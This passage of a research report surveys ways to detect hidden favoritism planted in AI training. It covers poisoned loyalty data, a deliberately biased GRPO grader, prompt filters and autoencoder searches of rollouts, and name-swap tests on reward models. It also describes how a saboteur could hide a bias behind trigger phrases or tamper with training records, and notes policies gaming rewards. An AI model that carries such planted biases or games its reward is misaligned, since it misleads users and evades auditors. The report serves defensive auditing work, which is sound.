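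| Share of loyalty conversations | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, loyalty conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A random sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 loyalty conversations respectively, so the monitor gave its top rating to very roughly 40 percent of the loyalty conversations. The counts are tiny, but a reviewer who finds one training example that encourages political violence has enough reason to investigate.

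The monitor didn't need the politician's name because the text was alarming no matter which politician it favored. A conversation that recommends firm X's accounting software would probably get a 1.

A bigger obstacle to using this method on rewards is that a biased grader may leave no incriminating text. Lamerton and Roger taught the loyalty through written examples, so such text was in the dataset before training began. A monitor that reads one answer at a time also cannot detect that some answers received slightly higher rewards than others.

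### A test with a biased grader

Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), working at LASR Labs, a research program in London, tested filters on training runs with a biased grader in *Insider Training*. They used GRPO to train Google's Gemma-3-12B with three scores. The first rewarded concise answers, the second rewarded praise of a target and penalized criticism of it, and the third rewarded coherent writing. The target was the United Kingdom in some runs and turkeys (the animal) in others. Few ordinary prompts give a model reason to mention turkeys, so they replaced some of the 500 training prompts with ones that invited the subject.

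The preference test had 50 questions, each a choice between the target and an alternative. The original model chose the target about 20 percent of the time. After 120 training steps with a quarter of the prompts replaced, the model chose it more than 40 percent of the time, for both targets.

They also asked the model to name its favorite country or animal in one word. Turkeys came up more often after training, but the United Kingdom did not. An investigator who relied on this question would have missed the favored country. Paired comparisons would have a better chance of finding it. They are practical for countries, since 195 countries make only 18,915 pairs, but there is no comparable list of all firms or people.

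The filters had to find the replaced prompts without knowing the target:

- **Judge.** GPT-5-mini reads up to 1,000 prompts together and lists suspicious themes, then checks every prompt against the list.
- **Word frequency.** This filter looks for words that are unusually common compared with a clean reference dataset.
- **Semantic.** This filter converts each prompt to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then removes prompts that sit much closer to other prompts in the suspect dataset than to those in the reference dataset.

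For each word $w$, the word-frequency filter computes

$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{f(w, D)}{f(w, D_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda / |D_{\text{ref}}|}$$

where $f$ is the word's share of all words, $D$ is the suspect dataset, $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, and $\lambda = 1$ prevents division by zero. If "turkey" makes up 0.5 percent of the words in $D$ and 0.01 percent in a large reference, its ratio is nearly 50. The filter removes every prompt that contains a word above some threshold.

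As a control, Draganov and colleagues removed 10 percent of the prompts at random. Each cell in the table gives the share of replacement prompts removed, followed by the share of ordinary prompts removed by mistake.

| Filter | Turkeys, new prompts (25% of data) | UK, new prompts (25%) | UK, prompts from an existing dataset (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |
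| Judge | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word frequency | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Semantic | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

The semantic filter would cut the share of turkey prompts from 25 percent to about 10, but the share of UK prompts only to about 24. The turkey prompts resemble each other and differ from everything else, whereas the UK prompts range from shortbread brands to university enrollments. The United Kingdom also appears in 2.2 percent of samples in Alpaca, the public dataset that supplied the ordinary prompts, compared with 0.1 percent for turkeys. Prompts about a little-known startup might therefore be as easy to find as the turkey prompts, while those about a large technology company would be hard to find, like the UK prompts.

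Draganov and colleagues then trained on the filtered prompts. For turkeys, the filters weakened the preference more than random removal did. For the United Kingdom, the results are hard to interpret. With the new UK prompts, the model chose the UK in 31 percent of comparisons after random removal, 31 percent after the word-frequency filter and 37 percent after the semantic filter, compared with more than 40 percent in the unfiltered run. But random removal leaves the proportion of UK prompts the same, so it shouldn't have had much effect. After the judge's filtering, the model chose the UK in only 14 percent of comparisons, less often than the original model did, even though the judge had removed no more of the UK prompts than random removal had.

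This looks like noise, because a rate of 31 percent on 50 questions has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, even before counting differences between training runs. Draganov and colleagues therefore say they can't rule out chance as the reason the preference failed to develop.

The filters also raise false alarms. In a clean dataset of harmful requests, which developers use to teach refusal, the word-frequency filter flagged 77.6 percent of the requests at a setting meant to flag 10 percent. The semantic filter flagged 13.6 percent. A large training run mixes many specialized datasets, so a prompt can easily be unusual for innocent reasons.

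They also ran a supervised version, using concise answers from a model told to love the target, with every explicit reference to the target removed. The filters caught between 2 and 16 percent of these examples and didn't weaken the preference.

### Why prompt filters can't see a biased score

If a developer runs training twice on the same 500 prompts, once with the pro-UK score and once without it, a filter that reads only prompts will flag the same ones both times. The detection rates in the table therefore measure how well each filter finds unusual prompts, not how well it finds a biased grader.

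The experiment was easier in this respect than many real cases would be. A saboteur doesn't need to add prompts if the grader favors a firm that users already ask about, and nobody adds them if the bias is accidental. Removing prompts about a subject can still help by giving the policy fewer chances to earn the biased reward, but this is hard when the subject is unknown.

The rollouts, unlike the prompts, change in response to the grader. As the policy learns to praise the United Kingdom, its later answers should contain more British words than its early ones. An investigator could use the early rollouts as the reference in the word-frequency formula and look for words that became more common. A normal run also changes a lot of vocabulary, so some of these words may be unrelated to the favoritism. This method also wouldn't catch a change in tone or emphasis, so the investigator would need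 to search the rollouts by meaning to find one.

### Turning rollouts into searchable features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into parts that people can often recognize. When a language model processes a word, its activity at one layer is a list of several thousand numbers, $x$. The autoencoder computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

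Here $a$ is a much longer list, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while penalizing activity in $a$, so only a few entries of $a$ are active for any word. Each entry, or feature, tends to respond to one concept, such as mentions of dogs. Another language model reads text that activates the feature and writes a label for it.

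The autoencoder can come from a different model than the one that wrote the text. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed texts through a "reader" model with about 61,500 labeled features. This is like checking every text against that many tags at once, most of which no investigator would have thought to try.

The method's test set had 10 texts with odd combinations of traits, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, hidden among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder search recovered the combinations. A language model that read the same 1,000 texts found them inconsistently, depending on the order of the texts. In Tulu-3's post-training data, the search also led to the model's learned habit of writing "I hope it is correct" after math prompts in a particular format. That phrase doesn't favor any party, but nobody had to know it beforehand,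 so the search could help an investigator who doesn't know which party a model favors.

### What a search of Diplomacy rollouts found

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of search to GRPO training. They trained a large Qwen3 model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. The reward came mostly from gaining territory, with small bonuses such as 0.02 for each message sent during movement phases. Each of two runs produced 3,200 rollouts, and the main analysis used 900 from the run that improved.

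One search used a sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features:

1. Pass each rollout through the reader model in overlapping chunks, and record which features are active in the text that the policy wrote.
2. Combine each feature's activity into one number per rollout, for example by adding it up.
3. Correlate that number with the training step, to find features that became more or less common.
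4. Have a language model label the strongest candidates and rate how useful each is for understanding behavior, then drop the low-rated ones.
5. Have a language model group features with similar meanings into a "Meta-Feature", and write a hypothesis about how the behavior changed.

Grouping features mattered because a single feature is seldom informative. Together, four features for Napoleon, empire and royal titles showed that the policy had begun to role-play as an emperor.

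In the other search, a language model summarized each rollout, cutting it from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, and then summarized the summaries from each training batch. A stronger model read the batch summaries and proposed hypotheses about what had changed.

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment, who did not know where the hypotheses came from, rated 90 percent of those from summaries as helpful, 85 percent of the Meta-Features and 63 percent of the single features. Because a plausible hypothesis may still be false, Yan and colleagues also tested whether each one helped language-model judges tell early rollouts from late ones. The judges saw two short excerpts, one from the first five batches and one from the last five, and guessed which came later, with and without the hypothesis. Guesses improved significantly with 26 of 29 Meta-Features (90 percent), 9 of 20 single features (45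 percent) and 3 of 14 hypotheses from summaries (21 percent), the group the developers had rated highest.

People found the task harder. With 32 volunteers, 7 of 12 autoencoder hypotheses improved accuracy and the other 5 lowered it. Only one of six hypotheses from summaries helped, and it is the most relevant here. This hypothesis, "Increasing Anti-German Focus", was that the policy increasingly attacked Germany and refused German proposals for demilitarized zones. It raised accuracy by 41 percentage points, to 89 percent.

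This search found a disfavored party without anyone supplying its name. But Germany here is a position on a game board, and attacking it may simply have been good strategy. The evidence is also mixed. Each hypothesis was tested on at most about 15 responses, and in the automated test a nearly identical hypothesis about challenging Germany gave no significant improvement. Yan and colleagues suspect that short excerpts put hypotheses from summaries at a disadvantage, because those hypotheses describe behavior that unfolds over a whole game.

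The autoencoder search also found that the policy was sending duplicate messages, which is unsurprising because each message earned a reward of 0.02. The policy had started writing duplicate diary entries as well, although these earned no reward. A correct list of what changed in training can therefore include behavior that no reward directly encouraged.

### Adding the rewards to the search

None of the reward's components mentioned Germany. A search for things that changed during training can therefore turn up the name of a favored or disfavored party, but it can't show that a grader preferred that party. The investigator still has to compare rewards, as in the goblin case, and the same is true when the name comes from questioning the finished model. A prompt filter needs even more follow-up, because it produces only a cluster of unusual prompts.

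A search can also use the rewards from the start. In one variation, Yan and colleagues correlated features with each rollout's reward instead of the training step, and about the same share of the resulting hypotheses passed the automated test. For tracing favoritism, advantages would work better than raw rewards, because an advantage measures a rollout's reward relative to other rollouts on the same task. This would in effect run the uplift test on every feature at once.

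Testing 262,000 features at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about 13,000 false findings by luck. Keeping the chance of even one false finding to 5 percent requires a difference of about 5.2 standard errors, compared with about 2 for a single named firm. In the earlier example of a firm with an uplift of 0.01, this would raise the number of useful groups needed from 460 to about 3,100. An investigator can use half of the log to choose, say, 20 candidates and the other half to test them, which lowers the threshold for those tests to about 3 standard errors.

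Human preference data simplifies the comparison because it labels one answer as preferred and the other as rejected. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to find concepts that separate the two before any training. In Dolci, a public preference dataset, they found signs that training would weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass its safeguards), and a model trained on the data did become less resistant. They also planted traits such as cheerfulness in 5 percent of a dataset, but this tested ways to suppress a known trait and does not show that the search would find an unknown one.

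If the grader can still be run, investigators can examine its preferences directly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible reasons for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, kept those that survived tests with altered answers, and identified six suspected biases. A bias toward one particular firm would probably not show up in only 50 pairs.

Features can also be too coarse. A reader model may have a feature for Germany but only a general one for software companies, so a bonus for one small firm would be diluted among all its rivals. A simpler approach might work better for favoritism. A program could list every company, country, person and product named in the rollouts and compute an uplift for each. None of these studies tried this. It would require far fewer tests than checking 262,000 features, and each result would already be tied to a specific name.

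All of this requires a training record that a saboteur couldn't edit. Forethought recommends that companies keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, partly so that auditors can use it after training. For reinforcement learning, the record would have to include the rollouts and their scores. Even a complete record won't reveal the favored party if that party never appears in the text, as when meaningless strings transmit the preference.

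## Testing the reward model or grader directly

The answers in a training log differ in many ways at once, so comparing their rewards takes many adjustments. If the grader still runs, an investigator can avoid most of these adjustments by choosing which answers to score. Two texts that are identical except for the firm's name should get the same score. If they consistently don't, the grader is responding to the name. This is the same entity swap used on the finished model, applied to the grader.

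### Setting up the test

The investigator first needs the grader that scored the training run, with the same version, prompt and rubric (its written scoring criteria). A newer version of the same grader may not be an adequate substitute. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a replacement grader can rank answers differently, and that no overall adjustment of its scores will restore the old ranking.

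The prompt can matter just as much. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave GPT-4o a list of positive and negative words and asked it to write one of two model names after each. In the ChatGPT web interface, 90 percent of its choices favored GPT over Claude. Through the API, which programmers use, the figure was 51 percent, about chance. The web version's standing instructions reportedly tell the model that it is ChatGPT. When the researchers added a line saying this in the API, the figure rose to 91 percent. When the line said that the model was Claude, the figure fell to 0.4 percent. So an investigator who tested the model without the grader's prompt could miss a bias that the prompt produces.

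To check the setup, the investigator rescores a few hundred logged rollouts and compares the new scores with the logged rewards. If they differ by more than the grader's own random variation, some part of the setup is wrong.

Changing a name can make a true sentence false, and a grader should score a false sentence lower. Putting the relevant facts in the prompt, so that they hold for whichever firm the text names, helps, as does trying several rivals. People can also judge a sample of the pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which tested reward models on features such as jargon, collected human judgments on 100 pairs per feature. It measured how often a model preferred the altered answer and, separately, how far the model's preferences differed from people's.

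If a judge sees both answers at once, their order can affect the result more than the name does. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that 55.4 percent of verdicts reversed when the two answers were swapped. Random noise alone would reverse at most half, so the judges must have had some preference for a position. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of judges on answers that contain advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap an average of 31.4 percent of the time. The investigator should therefore run every pair in both orders, so that a judge that always picks the first answer gives each firm exactly half of the wins.

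After testing the grader on purpose-built texts, the investigator takes real rollouts from the log, replaces firm X with a rival, and rescores them. Rollouts are messier, but they are what the grader scored during training.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose the grader gives text $i$ the score $s_i(X)$ when it names firm X and $s_i(Y)$ when it names firm Y. Over $n$ texts, the investigator can compute

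$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[s_i(X) - s_i(Y)\right], \qquad w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[s_i(X) > s_i(Y)\right], \qquad e = \frac{g}{\sigma_{\text{group}}}$$

Here $g$ is the mean score gap, $w$ is the win rate (counting a tie as half a win), and $\sigma_{\text{group}}$ is the usual standard deviation of rewards among rollouts for the same prompt.

The win rate measures how consistent a preference is but not how large. A reward model that always added 0.001 for firm X would have a win rate of 100 percent. Reporting the score gap as well avoids this problem. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reported both for a reward model that scored answers containing the word "AI" higher in 76.9 percent of 1,000 pairs. The mean score was 5.84 for answers with the word and 5.23 for those without it.

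The last measure, $e$, is the most useful for training. Under GRPO, if one answer in a large group names the firm, a small bonus of $g$ raises that answer's advantage by roughly $g/\sigma_{\text{group}}$. When rewards in the group have a standard deviation of 0.10, a gap of 0.02 raises the advantage by about 0.2. A slight bias matters most when answers are nearly tied, so it helps to compute $e$ for each group as well as for the average group.

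### How many pairs it takes

To tell a true win rate $p_1$ from an even 50 percent, the investigator needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - 0.5}\right)^2$$

pairs. Here $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms, $1-\beta$ is the power (the chance of detecting a real bias), and each $z$ is the matching point on the normal curve. For a 55 percent win rate, a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power, this gives

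$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times 0.497}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

If the score gaps are normally distributed, testing the mean gap instead of the win rate needs only about 500 pairs, because it also uses the size of each gap.

Screening 1,000 parties needs a stricter significance threshold, as the search over thousands of features did. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. This raises the first $z$ from 1.96 to 4.06 and the required sample to about 2,400 pairs per party, or 2.4 million in all.

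Scoring both texts in 2.4 million pairs may be affordable. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) made 10,944 calls to three recent models for about $36. At that price, the scoring would cost about $16,000. A judge that reasons at length before answering would cost much more.

Each pair also has to use a different text from the others. Popov asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Each document had six possible filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude.md", and each model marked every combination of document and filename 152 times. On average, Sonnet marked documents labeled as Claude's 0.10 lower than documents labeled as a rival's, with a standard error of 0.02. But the differences for the four documents were −0.09, −0.56, −0.49 and +0.75. Treating these four as a sample of all documents gives a standard error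 of about 0.30, fifteen times larger. The repeated calls gave a precise estimate of Sonnet's bias on these four documents but little evidence about its bias on others.

### What audits of reward models have found

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added short statements of identity to the start of answers. They used two measures. Auto-influence puts different prefixes on the same answer and asks how far the win rate departs from 50 percent:

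$$\omega = w(p_1, p_2) - 0.5$$

Cross-influence puts prefix $p_1$ on the better of two different answers and $p_2$ on the worse one, then asks how much less (or more) often the reward model picks the better answer:

$$\alpha = \text{acc}(p_1, p_2) - \text{acc}(\text{no prefixes})$$

One of their reward models learned from votes on a legal advice forum. Without prefixes, it picked the better answer 79 percent of the time. The table compares each prefix with no prefix.

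| Prefix | Win rate on identical answers | Change in accuracy, prefix on the better answer | Change in accuracy, prefix on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | 98.8% | +9.0 points | −18.0 points |
| "I am a man." | 93.0% | +1.6 | −3.7 |
| "I am black." | 99.4% | +8.0 | −15.2 |
| "I am hispanic." | 94.7% | +7.3 | −11.6 |
| "I am white." | 90.6% | +0.8 | −4.7 |

"I am a man" won 93 percent of the comparisons between identical answers but lowered the grader's accuracy by only 3.7 points when it was attached to the worse answer. It mostly broke ties, while "I am a woman" often outweighed a real difference in quality. An investigator could test for favoritism toward a firm in the same way, by naming the firm in the worse answer and measuring how often the grader still picks the better one.

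These prefixes are odd ways to begin an answer, and the results varied with the training data. Reward models trained on a set of machine-written answers generally scored answers higher when they had no gender prefix. The direction of a bias in one reward model therefore poorly predicts its direction in another.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a major benchmark at the time. Answer length affected the scores of all five, although several newer models penalized long answers instead of favoring them. The reward models also penalized expressions of doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

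Fein and colleagues also looked for a preference for the style of particular language models. For an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, they computed

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

where $s_m$ is the log-probability that model $m$ gives the answer, per byte of text. A high value means that the answer looks more typical to model $m$ than to the other models in a panel of ten. Over 4,800 answers, they correlated this value with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in absolute size, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual models. By their estimate, that accounts for 4 to 16 percent of the variation in how answers ranked. Some of this could be quality, since answers typical of a stronger model may simply be better.

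A preference for Llama's style is also different from a preference for Meta, the company that makes Llama. In reinforcement learning, all the rollouts in a group come from the same policy, so the style preference could make the policy write more like Llama without making it recommend Meta's products.

### Graders that favor a company or country

The closest evidence comes from general-purpose language models acting as judges, not from graders in a known training run.

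In one experiment, Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate a proposal for security software on a seven-point scale. When the system prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, it rated the software 5.74 if the software ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Gemini. When the prompt identified the model as Gemini, the scores were 5.60 and 5.88. The 0.12-point gap in the first case equals 0.74 standard deviations because the model's ratings varied so little. Across 12 such experiments with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models' ratings favored the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6 percent of the time. In repeats of half of these experiments, telling the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly reduced this favoritism. Both models are now old, and a grader's prompt may not mention an identity.

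*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for country bias by asking four models how far they agreed with statements, changing only the supposed source. All four agreed less when the source was "a person from China" than when no source was named. DeepSeek Reasoner, made by a Chinese company, had the largest average drop, 6.2 percent, and its agreement fell by about 24 percent on geopolitically sensitive material. This suggests that a grader can be biased against its maker's country.

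Brands have a similar effect on models' recommendations. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models were offered ten skincare products with the same specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones, and the real brand dominated their recommendations. The experiment measured what the models recommended, and a judge might not show the same preference when scoring other models' recommendations.

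It is less clear whether judges favor text from their own maker's models. Awuni and colleagues found that a common measure of this favoritism mostly captured how good the models were (a correlation of 0.95). After they corrected for this by comparing different judges on answers from the same source, each of four families of downloadable models still favored its own by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

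*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with newer models. The judges scored sets of story elements that models had picked from a list of 200, so there was no prose style to recognize. Controlling for quality and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score eliminated the overall preference for a judge's own selections. But calling a selection "your own" instead of "another language model's" raised its score by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. The two results are compatible if judges respond to both familiar writing and labels, but labels are easier for an investigator to check. A filename or author field that reaches the grader could be enough to shift its scores.

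### Searching for preferences nobody suspected

A swap test requires choosing a name in advance. *RewardExplainer* instead tests proposed reasons for a grader's scores. For each reason, it adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring of two answers and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The reason passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The best version was trained using the reward model's own reactions. On 300 new pairs, with three reasons for each, its reasons passed 48 percent of the time for one reward model, compared with 36 percent for reasons GPT-4o proposed without this training.

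The six biases it identified in one reward model concern presentation, such as padding, polished wording and precise-looking estimates of uncertainty, and none involves a party. The same two-way test would also work for a firm's name. It is stricter than a one-way test because a rewrite that accidentally improves an answer passes only half of it.

*RewardExplainer* also retrained this reward model on examples in which the worse answer had the suspected feature. The model's average score on a benchmark of such flaws rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the biases.

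A more exhaustive method is to test every possible short answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 or 256,000, depending on the model) as the reply. One reward model scored "LOVE" and "felicity" highest, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first.

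To compare these preferences with people's, Christian and colleagues used the reward models to score about 7,500 things, people and concepts that website visitors had ranked through 1.8 million comparisons. The reward models agreed only moderately with the visitors (the average rank correlation was 0.29). One of the largest disagreements was over "Black people", which the visitors ranked around 200th and the reward models ranked 6,591st on average. They suggest that training against harmful text taught the reward models to penalize mentions of certain groups, even in harmless contexts. The visitors weren't a representative sample, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

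This second version would suit a search for a favored firm, because most company names span several tokens. The investigator would ask which accounting software to buy and score a list of company names as answers. Common words tended to score higher even after Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive the words were, so the investigator should compare a famous firm with equally famous ones. Some answers also scored well both for questions about the best thing and for questions about the worst. If firm X scores high as the company to hire and also as the company to avoid, the scores may reflect the name itself rather than a preference for the firm.

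Varying the prompt makes such a search less dependent on one wording. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used 54 prompts, half positive and half negative. But a one-word reply is very unlike a full rollout, so a name that scores well here is a candidate for a proper swap test.

### How a grader can pass and still be the source

A bias can be strong in some contexts and nearly cancel out in the average. In Popov's experiment, Gemini 4 Argon marked documents "from Chen" only 0.05 lower on average than documents "from Sergey". Yet Chen's name raised the score of an exam answer by 0.24 and lowered the score of a book extract by 0.35. For Sonnet, Popov estimated that only 19 percent of the variation due to labels was the same across documents. Four documents are too few to settle that figure, but in a second experiment with 90 machine-written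 texts, the effects of labels also depended on the text.

A label's effect can depend on how the text is given to the model. On the exam answer, the Claude label raised Sonnet's mark by 0.69 when the text was part of the prompt and lowered it by 0.28 when the text was in an uploaded file.

An investigator can look for context-specific bias by scoring the original and name-swapped versions of each text several times. If the score gaps between versions vary more across texts than repeated scoring of one text would explain, the grader has such a bias, even if the mean gap is zero. It then helps to group the texts by environment and subject, and to retest the groups with the largest gaps on new texts. A saboteur might have limited the bias to prompts with a certain phrase, and a swap test that never uses the phrase will miss it. Swapping names in rollouts from each environment gives the best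 chance of including the phrase.

A grader that ignores the name can also reward favoritism if it rewards something that tends to accompany the name. Suppose the policy describes firm X's products accurately and confidently, but writes "I'm not entirely sure" when it recommends a rival. A grader with the bias against expressed uncertainty that Fein and colleagues measured would give higher scores to the answers about firm X. The swap test would not detect this, because swapping the name leaves the expression of uncertainty in place. OpenAI's personality reward may have worked similarly, if it rewarded playfulness and the playful answers tended to mention goblins.

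Comparing the swap gap with the uplift from the training log can reveal this. If answers that name firm X score 0.10 higher than other answers to the same task, but changing the name changes the score by only 0.01, most of the uplift comes from other features of those answers. The investigator can alter these one at a time, for example by removing the expressions of doubt. Correcting the reward model for just one feature may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several overlapping features that each carry some information about quality, so correcting for one can push training toward another.

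Some of these features reflect real quality. If firm X's better documentation helps the policy write better code, a fair grader will reward that code. The policy may then choose firm X even for jobs where a rival would work equally well. The grader has judged each answer correctly, so the remedy is more likely to be a wider range of tasks.

### Favoritism built into an environment

Many environments for coding and other agent tasks check the result with a program instead of a judge, and that program can still favor a vendor. For example, a task might ask the policy to store a file in the cloud without specifying a provider. If the test uses firm X's software library to check for the file, a working solution on a rival's service fails.

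Suppose three of eight rollouts use firm X and five use a rival, and all eight solutions work. The test gives the three solutions that use firm X a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so GRPO gives advantages of +1.29 to the solutions with firm X and −0.77 to the rest. With a fair test, all eight would have earned 1 and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. The bias is as large as the reward allows, even though whoever wrote the test may simply have used the provider they knew.

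To audit such an environment, the investigator writes equivalent solutions with each vendor's product and runs them through the same checks. The investigator should also check the setup, since the environment might have only firm X's tools installed, block network access to rivals, or include a manual for just one service. If every rollout has to use firm X's products, comparisons within a group can't reward choosing firm X over a rival. But they can still make the policy better at using those products, which could give firm X an advantage in later tasks where the policy has a choice.

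### From a biased grader to a biased policy

Finding a biased grader shows only that training could have taught the favoritism. Fein and colleagues did not examine whether policies pick up the biases they found, and Christian and colleagues say it is unclear how a reward model's quirks interact with the penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point. The policy might never have named firm X in the environment where this grader was used, or another reward component could have cancelled the grader's bonus.

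The investigator can also rescore the training log. For each group in which only some answers name firm X, the investigator replaces the name with a comparable rival's, runs the grader again and recomputes the advantages with the training code. In the earlier four-answer example, where the bonus depends only on the name, the swap would remove the whole gap in average advantage. Adding up these changes over the run shows how much the name itself pushed the policy, and at which steps. If that push was close to zero throughout, the grader's bias probably didn't cause the favoritism, even if it was strong in swap tests. If the push was large, and the checkpoints show favoritism rising over the same steps, the grader is much more likely to be the cause.

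## Where a grader's own bias comes from

If a swap test shows that a grader scores answers higher when they name firm X, the investigator next has to find where the grader got this preference. A language model acting as judge may have picked it up from its written instructions or in pretraining. A reward model may have picked it up from the existing language model it started as, called the base model, or from its training data, which consists of pairs of answers that people or other models have labeled as better and worse. The bias could be in those labels or in the answers themselves, which an earlier policy often wrote. The repair depends on the source. Rewriting a rubric, for example, won't necessarily remove a preference that the judge learned in pretraining.

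To separate the possible origins, the investigator changes one of them, keeps the rest the same, and repeats the swap test.

| Possible origin | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or rubric | The text of the grader's prompt | The judge model and the answers it scores |
| Base model | The model from which the grader is built | The preference labels and training settings |
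| Preference labels | The people or models who do the labeling | The base model and the pairs of answers |
| Policy that wrote the answers | The policy | The base model, the labelers and their instructions |

If changing one thing makes the preference for firm X disappear, that thing was probably its source. If the preference only shrinks, it may have more than one source. Changing the prompt only requires scoring the answers again, but the other three tests require training new reward models.

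### Instructions and rubrics

Instructions can favor a party by name. Finke and Casper cite the example of xAI's chatbot Grok. The company's head of engineering said someone had modified the system prompt so that Grok would refuse queries that surfaced sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok was answering users, not grading, but a similar line in a grader's prompt could lower the score of every answer that cited such sources.

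A rubric can also shift a judge's preferences without naming anyone. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, kept the judge model fixed and changed only its rubric. In one test of harmlessness judgments, the change slightly raised the judge's agreement with human labels on the benchmark used to check the rubric, from 68.6 to 70.6 percent, but lowered it from 82.6 to 54.7 percent on a different set of conversations. The same rubric lowered the agreement of two other judge models on those conversations by about 19 and 22 points, so the shift came largely from the rubric rather than one model's quirks. A majority vote of three judges barely helped.

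These rubrics changed general preferences, such as how readily a judge favored refusals, not preferences between firms. But they show why an investigator should test a suspect rubric on the kinds of answers the policy wrote in training. Reading the rubric may not be enough, because human reviewers tended to prefer the altered rubrics to the originals.

### The base model

Christian and colleagues asked reward models for the greatest thing ever. One built on Google's Gemma favored "love" and one built on Meta's Llama favored "freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* investigates whether the base models caused the difference.

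They first compared ten leading reward models, all built on Gemma or Llama. Each scored words from a list that psychologists use to study two kinds of values. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual achievement, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. When the prompt asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the prompt asked for something bad, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the 10 highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included 5 communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based model, they included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

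This comparison alone can't rule out differences in how developers trained the ten models. Christian and colleagues therefore measured the probability that small versions of Gemma and Llama gave to the same words before being trained as reward models. The pattern already appeared in both the versions trained to follow instructions and those that had only been pretrained.

They also searched the whole shared vocabulary for the words on which the instruction-trained models differed most. For a word to which Gemma gives probability $p$ and Llama gives probability $q$, they computed

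$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

The difference in log probabilities is, up to a constant and a scale factor, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from Gemma. Multiplying by the average probability keeps words that are very unlikely under both models from dominating the list. If Llama gives a word a probability of 40 percent and Gemma gives it 10 percent, the score is about 0.35. A word with probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0001 percent has the same ratio but a score 100,000 times smaller.

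For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked first out of about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same preference pairs with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the public Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing, although both kept learning from the same labels.

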